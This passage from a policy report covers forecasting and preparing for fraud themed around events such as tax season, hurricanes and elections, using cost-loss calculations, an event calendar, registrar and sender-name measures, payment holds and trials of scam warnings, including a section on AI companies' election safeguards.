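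Forecasts that give a probability need another scoring rule. IARPA's was 1 − (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that April's reports will be at least double February's scores 0.91 if they are and 0.51 if they aren't. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.75. If such events happen 70% of the time, the first forecaster has the higher average, 0.79. The rule can't score a word like "elevated", which security researchers used in their midterm warning.

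For hurricanes, teams would register a conditional rule before the Atlantic season opens on 1 June. The rule might predict the number of charity-scam sites in the two weeks after landfall from the storm's strength, the population in its path and the domains registered beforehand. The scorer would apply it to every hurricane that reached the US coast, including those that attracted no fraud. As the ordinary two-week level, the scorer could use half the number of charity scams that Kaur and colleagues' system found in four weeks of October 2026, provided the system did not change. If only one hurricane made landfall, the test would continue into the next season.

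A language model's training data may include reports of past hurricanes and tax scams, so a good "forecast" of the 2024 season could be recalled from that data. Teams would have to test language models on events that happen after registration, record the exact model version, and keep the news articles that each model received. They could then have the same model forecast each week with and without the news to see whether the news improved its forecasts.

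## An event calendar and defences prepared in advance

Banks and agencies can start preparing for event-themed fraud now, although nobody has yet shown how accurately it can be forecast. How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what a defence costs and how much fraud it would stop.

### When preparing is worth the cost

Suppose a defence costs C and would avert a loss of L if a surge came, and the chance of a surge is p. Preparing the defence saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile when pL > C, or p > C/L. Meteorologists use the same rule for decisions such as whether to grit a road before a possible frost.

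L is usually much smaller than the total loss, because no defence stops all the fraud. C includes staff, software and the harm to genuine customers whose payments or messages the defence holds up.

| Defence | Cost (C) | Loss averted in a surge (L) | Prepare if the chance of a surge is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a protected sender name for texts | S$700 | S$50,000 | 1.4% |
| Ten extra fraud staff for six weeks | S$120,000 | S$200,000 | 60% |

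The S$700 is a real first-year price from Singapore, a S$500 set-up fee plus S$200 a year for each name, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA to implement full SMS Sender ID registration from 31 January 2023*. The other figures are illustrative.

A bank that puts the chance of a tax-season surge at 95% should pay for both defences. If it puts the chance of a hurricane in its region this year at 20%, it should register the name now but wait to hire staff. If a storm forecast later raises the chance of landfall to 70%, it should hire them.

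Scheduled events need little forecasting skill because the chance of a surge is already high. In tax season, any forecast between 60% and 100% leads the bank to hire. Even a perfect forecaster would save it only the cost of hiring in the 5% of years without a surge, an average of S$6,000 a year. Without storm forecasts, the bank would do best never to hire for hurricanes, and would lose an average of S$40,000 a year that hiring could have prevented. With perfect forecasts, it would hire only in hurricane years, at an average cost of S$24,000 a year, and so save S$16,000 a year.

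The size of a scheduled surge still matters. If the extra staff could avert only S$100,000 of losses in tax season, hiring them would lose money even if the surge were certain. Last year's losses are a reasonable guide to the size of this year's surge, except after a shock such as the 2016 arrests of tax callers.

The rule also applies to a phone game that lets people in Uganda practise handling scams, which Bird and Mazer (2026) tested in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*. They estimate that offering it nationally would save users $3.5 million to $4.5 million a year. It would cost about $30,000 a year if phone companies carried it free of charge, or $789,000 at commercial rates. Taking the lower saving, the game is worth offering if the trial's results have at least a 0.9% chance of holding nationally when carried free, or about a 23% chance at commercial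 rates.

Applying the rule each week shows when to stand down the ten extra staff. They cost S$20,000 a week, so if they stop half of the extra fraud, they are worth keeping while that fraud exceeds S$40,000 a week.

### The calendar

Many defences can be partly prepared months ahead at little cost, by writing warnings, agreeing contacts and training staff. The more expensive steps, such as holding payments or calling in staff, can wait until the event is close. For unscheduled events, the table therefore gives both a time to prepare and a trigger for activating the defences.

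| Event | Likely impersonated | Main channels | Prepare | Stand down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax filing, due 15 April | IRS, employers, accountants, brokers | Email, texts, calls | November; extra staff from January | Early May, with a brief return before 15 October |
| Medicare enrolment, 15 October to 7 December | Medicare, insurers | Calls, adverts, websites | September | January |
| Student loans, July to September | Education Department, loan companies | Calls, texts | June | October |
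| US general election, November | Candidates, election offices, fundraising platforms | Email, texts, fake shops | January, before the primaries | December |
| Black Friday to Christmas | Retailers, parcel firms, charities | Adverts, fake shops, texts | October | End of January |
| Football World Cup | Organiser, ticket sellers, visa offices | Websites, adverts, resale markets | Before tickets go on sale | A month after the final |
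| Hurricane season, June to November | Charities, FEMA, insurers, builders | Donation pages, calls, texts, doorstep | May; switch on when forecasters expect landfall | A month after landfall for donations; a year or more for repairs |
| Wildfire season, dates vary by region | As for hurricanes | As for hurricanes | Before the season; switch on at the first large evacuation order | A month for donations; two to three years for repairs |
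| Disaster declaration | FEMA and other aid agencies | Calls, texts, visits | Wording ready all year; switch on the same day | When aid applications close |
| New relief payment | Tax or benefits agency | Texts, email | Before the government announces it | After the last payments arrive |
| Large outage | The affected company and its support staff | Calls, email, fake help pages | Wording ready all year; switch on within hours | Two weeks after service returns |

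The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. The tax, World Cup and hurricane dates are based on measured rises in domains or reports. The student-loan dates are based on one summer's scam reports. The Medicare and outage rows are informed guesses, and so are most of the stand-down dates, which each organisation should replace with dates based on its own weekly figures.

A fixed calendar will also miss some surges. In Stemler and Fetterman's data, domains with insurance words became more common from February 2024 and peaked in April, after months of news about rising premiums. Some mentioned Medicare, although its autumn enrolment period was half a year away. An insurer would therefore need to add a trigger based on news, such as reports of a large price rise.

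Ending extra defences too soon after an election is risky. Jeremy Fuchs of Check Point said in CyberScoop's *Election threats are focused on campaign systems, not voting machines* that criminals often save stolen logins for later, unrelated attacks. A fundraising platform might stop its extra checks on new shops in December but should keep protecting accounts whose passwords have leaked.

The dates are American. A British bank would replace 15 April with 31 January, when online tax returns are due.

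### Watch lists for themed domains

A watch list is a set of keywords that software compares with each day's new domains. Stemler and Fetterman recommend working out which organisations fraudsters would imitate after an event, then turning those names into search patterns that include misspellings. Analysts tag each match with the event and the imitated organisation, so related sites appear together. Banks, charities and security companies can all do this, and they can write the list for a storm or a tournament months ahead.

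A watch list can identify sites to inspect, but it can't justify blocking them because so few themed domains are fraudulent. In ICANN's pandemic project, Lloyd's team checked each matching domain against four public sources of threat reports. If the evidence was weak, they checked again every seven days for up to four weeks. A person then decided whether to send the registrar a report with the evidence and, where useful, a screenshot.

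ICANN's team required several independent reports and ignored scores that only estimated a probability of fraud. This protected innocent owners but was slow, and the registrar or web host had often already acted by the time the evidence was strong enough. Lloyd's count of malicious domains also begins in May 2020, a month after registrations peaked. ICANN had to choose its sources, standard of evidence and report format during the surge, but all three could be ready before the next one.

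### Registrar checks and faster takedown

Registrars can make fraudulent domains harder to buy. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study coordinated by ICANN, examined about 28,000 domains that criminals had registered for phishing and that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. It looked at how 73 features, such as price, payment methods and identity checks, related to the number of these domains at each combination of registrar and domain ending.

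Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious domains, so a two-dollar discount was associated with about 2.2 times as many. Strict registration rules, such as limiting a domain ending to residents of one region, were associated with 63% fewer. Registrars that let customers' software open accounts or buy domains automatically had 401% more, or about five times as many. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) adds that phishing domains cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for harmless ones.

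These are correlations, and a registrar that tightened its rules might only send criminals elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier case in which China's .cn registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements, and spammers switched to other domain endings. A stricter policy at one company would protect that company's reputation more than the public. However, Interisle found that some registrars and registries grew in 2025 without attracting unusual levels of abuse, so stricter rules need not drive away honest customers.

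Nosyk and colleagues found that takedown speed had little effect on how many malicious domains a registrar attracted, and suggest that criminals profit even from short-lived sites. But their study included only domains taken down within a month, so it can't compare fast registrars with those that never act. It also didn't count victims. Many of the victims' visits in Oest and colleagues' data came after detection, so immediate takedown could have prevented them even if criminals had kept registering just as many sites.

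Registrars currently have to assess only the domain that someone reports, so a criminal with 50 sites can lose them one at a time. GNSO, the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic endings such as .com, published its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) for comment in August 2026. It proposes that a registrar with good evidence against one domain should have to investigate others linked to it, for example through the same customer account.

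This would help less with event-themed fraud than with ordinary phishing. The working group ruled out predictions of future abuse as a trigger, so a hurricane forecast would not oblige a registrar to check anything. Registrars would not have to search each other's customers. The obligation covers only technical abuse such as phishing and malware, so a fake charity with an invented name might fall outside it.

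### Protected sender names

The sender of a text message can normally choose the name shown at the top, so a fraudster can use the name of a bank or tax office. A sender-name register lists which organisations may use which names, so phone companies can block or mark messages that use a name without permission.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), working with the police and phone companies, set up a voluntary register of sender names for text messages in March 2022. Phone companies blocked texts that misused a registered name, but IMDA (2022) acknowledged that fraudsters could still use unregistered names. IMDA made registration compulsory from 31 January 2023. For about six months, phone companies labelled texts from unregistered names as likely scams, after which they were to block them.

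Scams by text fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS*. The register probably caused only part of the fall, because IMDA created it in response to a surge. Commsrisk, a site about the phone industry, reported that texts accounted for 10% of scam reports in 2021 and about 8% in the second quarter of 2022. If the total number of scam reports stayed constant, a 64% fall to 8% implies that texts made up about 22% of reports in late 2021, more than twice their share for the whole year. Text scams might well have dropped sharply from that peak without a register.

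Australia started its own SMS sender ID register on 1 July 2026. Australians had lost nearly $18 million to text scams the year before, and organisations had registered more than 17,000 names shortly before the launch, according to *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026) by ACMA, the country's communications regulator. Phones show "Unverified" in place of an unregistered name, and phone companies face penalties of up to $250,000 for each breach (ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026)). The 2027 tax season will be a better test of the register than its first few months, if ACMA publishes the number of scam texts that used a false name before and after the launch.

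A register covers only sender names. Singapore's rules exempt texts from ordinary mobile numbers, and iMessages bypass phone companies' systems. Calls need a separate check that the displayed number belongs to the caller, and a caller who passes can still be a fraudster.

### Payment delays and extra staff

Banks and payment companies can hold an unusual payment, which gives the customer time to talk to someone and the bank time to check the recipient's account. The hold comes at the last point before the money leaves, so it works whatever story the fraudster used. It should suit donation fraud, because most genuine charities can wait a day for a gift.

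The published evidence on these defences is mostly opinion. The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay, Opinium shows banks' scam warnings fail* reports that 75% of British adults thought delays of up to 72 hours were ineffective, and that 33% read warnings before paying. Tunic Pay sells an alternative to such warnings. Opinions about a delay are also weak evidence of its effect, because a customer who believes a scammer will think the delay is pointless.

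Better evidence supports checking who is paying. The OECD cites European regulators' finding that card payments were less prone to fraud when the customer had confirmed them in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This check stops a thief with a stolen card number, but it does little to protect a customer who has been persuaded to pay, because they will confirm the payment willingly.

The Australian bank ANZ moved from educating customers towards preventing losses directly, and reported that customers' scam losses fell 15% between October 2024 and June 2025 (nestegg's *Inside ANZ's $100m scam-fight playbook*). Losses reported to the National Anti-Scam Centre rose 26% over the first half of 2025. The contrast is encouraging, but ANZ's figure doesn't show which measure worked or whether fraudsters moved to other banks' customers. A bank could test payment delays by holding a random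 half of its borderline payments for 24 hours and comparing how many customers in each half later reported fraud.

Extra staff matter because delays and filters create work. Suppose a team can review 500 held payments a day and a surge brings 800. After ten days the backlog reaches 3,000, and a new case waits six days for review. A fraud that the team could have stopped on the first day may then be waiting in the queue with genuine payments to builders and charities. Agencies have seldom published figures on how much fraud additional staff prevent, so each bank would need to estimate L from its own records.

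### Trials of scam warnings

In the largest recent trial, Bird and Mazer's experiment with 27,162 mobile-money users in Uganda, practice with a phone game reduced fraud losses, but warnings alone did not help. The game is an interactive story in which players make choices under time pressure and hear the consequences. It teaches them to pause, check through a trusted channel, then refuse or report. Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud than the comparison group and had filed 67% more fraud complaints.

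Bird and Mazer also sent text reminders about fraud. People who had played the game filed more complaints after receiving the reminders. The texts did not significantly improve the skills of people who had not played. An agency that repeated this programme would see complaints rise while losses fell, and a forecaster who relied on complaints would wrongly record a surge in fraud.

In India, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a similar idea in *ShieldUp!*, randomly assigning 3,000 people to a 15-minute game about scammers' tactics, a set of official awareness videos and tips, or an unrelated game. Players of the scam game became better at recognising scams than either other group, and kept the improvement for 21 days. However, the researchers did not follow up with the group that played the unrelated game, so they could not check whether it had also improved by then. They measured judgements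 about invented scenarios, not financial losses.

A single warning in the middle of a scam may come too late. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 60 people went through a simulated scam call, and half received one warning. The warned group was slightly more suspicious than the other, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.34). With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

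Short warnings sometimes work. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes a US experiment in which Burke and colleagues showed some of 2,600 people a brief video or text about investment fraud. Those people were less likely to express interest in fraudulent investments, and a follow-up found that the effect faded but lasted at least six months. The warning closely matched the test, which may explain why it worked better than Uganda's general reminders. The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* credits Australian letters to likely victims with a 75% reduction in risky transfers. Letters to people already in danger may well work better than broadcasts, but the summary doesn't report the number of recipients or a comparison group.

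If the effects of a warning last between three weeks and six months, one issued in January could cover the whole US tax filing season, while one issued the previous summer might not.

### When people stop trusting genuine messages

Warnings can make people suspicious of genuine offers and messages as well as fraudulent ones. Roy and colleagues found that both the game and the videos made people more doubtful of genuine cashback offers and discounts, though this effect had disappeared after 21 days. In an online experiment in Kenya by Kubilay and colleagues, people became more sceptical of both real and fake messages but no better at telling them apart.

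Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, found that lessons of up to 25 minutes raised 780 small-business owners' trust in digital finance and confidence in spotting fraud in Nigeria, but did not significantly improve their ability to spot it. A code that the sender could attach to prove a message was genuine didn't make people more willing to respond. In Uganda, by contrast, trained users saved and borrowed more through mobile money and felt safer doing so.

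None of these trials repeated warnings week after week, as banks and agencies do, so they can't show whether constant warnings cause lasting distrust. Barasa et al. (2026) registered an experiment in Kenya this July, *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use*, that will measure how beliefs about scams change people's responses to genuine and fraudulent texts. They have not yet reported results.

Until then, a simple calculation supports concentrating warnings on surges. Suppose a warning makes people ignore an extra 5% of all unexpected messages. If one message in ten is fraudulent, then out of 1,000 messages they avoid 5 more frauds and miss 45 more genuine messages. If a surge makes half of the messages fraudulent, they avoid 25 more frauds and miss 25 more genuine messages.

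Banks can also make their genuine messages easier to trust. PaymentsJournal's *Why Fraud in Bank Communications Has Been So Hard to Shake* quotes an analyst who says a fraud alert should describe the transaction and tell customers to call a number they already have, such as the one on their card. The analyst says an alert should never contain a link or ask for information.

### Preparing for tax season

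The IRS already has much of this in place. Its Security Summit is a standing partnership with state tax agencies and the tax industry, so the organisations that would see a new lure first already know whom to tell. The IRS describes the Summit's work as mainly education about identity theft and other fraud, and its March 2026 announcement includes no estimate of how much fraud the partnership prevents.

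The announcement and its Dirty Dozen list came out on Slam the Scam Day, almost six weeks before the deadline but 23 days after the largest campaign in Microsoft's account of the season. The year before, reports of IRS impersonation had begun to rise in January. Moving the day to mid-January would cost almost nothing and would reach people before most of the fraud.

The announcement's most durable advice was that the IRS generally makes first contact by post and doesn't phone to demand immediate payment or threaten arrest. This helps people recognise a genuine approach even when the lure is new.

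### AI companies' election rules

AI companies can prepare too, because some fraudsters use their products. According to Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 recommending measures against deceptive election content. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the company's response and was updated on 20 October, two weeks before the vote.

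OpenAI directed ChatGPT users to voting information compiled with election officials. It banned political adverts on its platform and the use of its products to mass-produce campaign messages for or against a candidate. Requests for pictures of election interference produced cartoons instead of realistic images. OpenAI also added invisible watermarks to its images and offered a tool to detect them. Six days before the vote, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reported that the company had since set up a temporary "war room" to watch for misuse of its products and unexpected behaviour by its models.

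Most of these rules address political deception, but a fake campaign shop needs only ordinary product descriptions and pictures of T-shirts, which an honest seller might also request. The voting information is probably more useful against fraud, because someone who can find the real registration page in ChatGPT has less need to follow a link in a text message. Anthropic tested whether its Claude models look up current information, using more than 600 questions about the midterms. Two models searched the web in 92% and 95% of cases, but the tests did not cover scams.

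Watermarks are needed because chatbots are bad at recognising AI-made media. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, most chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. But a watermark helps only if someone checks for it, and criminals can use other companies' models or run freely downloadable ones.

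AI companies could extend the useful part of these plans to other events on the calendar. When people ask a chatbot where to donate after a hurricane, it could refer them to the IRS's list of recognised charities. The company could also report how many requests to build disaster-donation pages it refused in the weeks before and after landfall. This would be one of the first direct measures of AI's role in a surge of fraud.

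### Genuine charities and new relief sites

A genuine relief fund set up the day after a flood has most of the features that trigger fraud filters. Its domain is new and contains the name of the disaster, its website may have only one page, and it asks strangers for money. In the earlier example of 10,000 themed domains, even the best system flagged almost two harmless sites for every fraud. If a web host automatically removed every flagged site, many genuine appeals would lose donations in the week when people were most willing to give.

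Sender-name registers create the same problem. ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) warned that phones would group texts from unregistered senders together, so a community group's message could appear beside possible scams. A volunteer group formed during an emergency has had no time to register. In the cost-loss rule, this harm is part of C. If a filter costs $20,000 to run and averts $200,000 in losses during a surge, it is worth using when the chance of a surge is above 10%. If the filter also causes genuine charities to lose $100,000 in donations, the threshold rises to 60%.

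To give innocent owners some protection, the GNSO group proposed that registrars should not assume one criminal controls every domain that shares a single feature, since unrelated customers may use the same reseller or privacy service. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* argues that owners also need a clear way to challenge a suspension. For a disaster appeal, that process would have to take hours, because most donors would have moved on if the site were restored a month later.

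A gentler option is for payment companies to accept donations to a new appeal but hold the payout until the organiser proves who they are. Donors can get their money back if the appeal is fake, and a genuine charity receives everything a few days late. Emergency agencies could reduce the delay by checking local charities, domains and sender names each May, before the hurricane season, and giving phone and payment companies a list of those they have verified.
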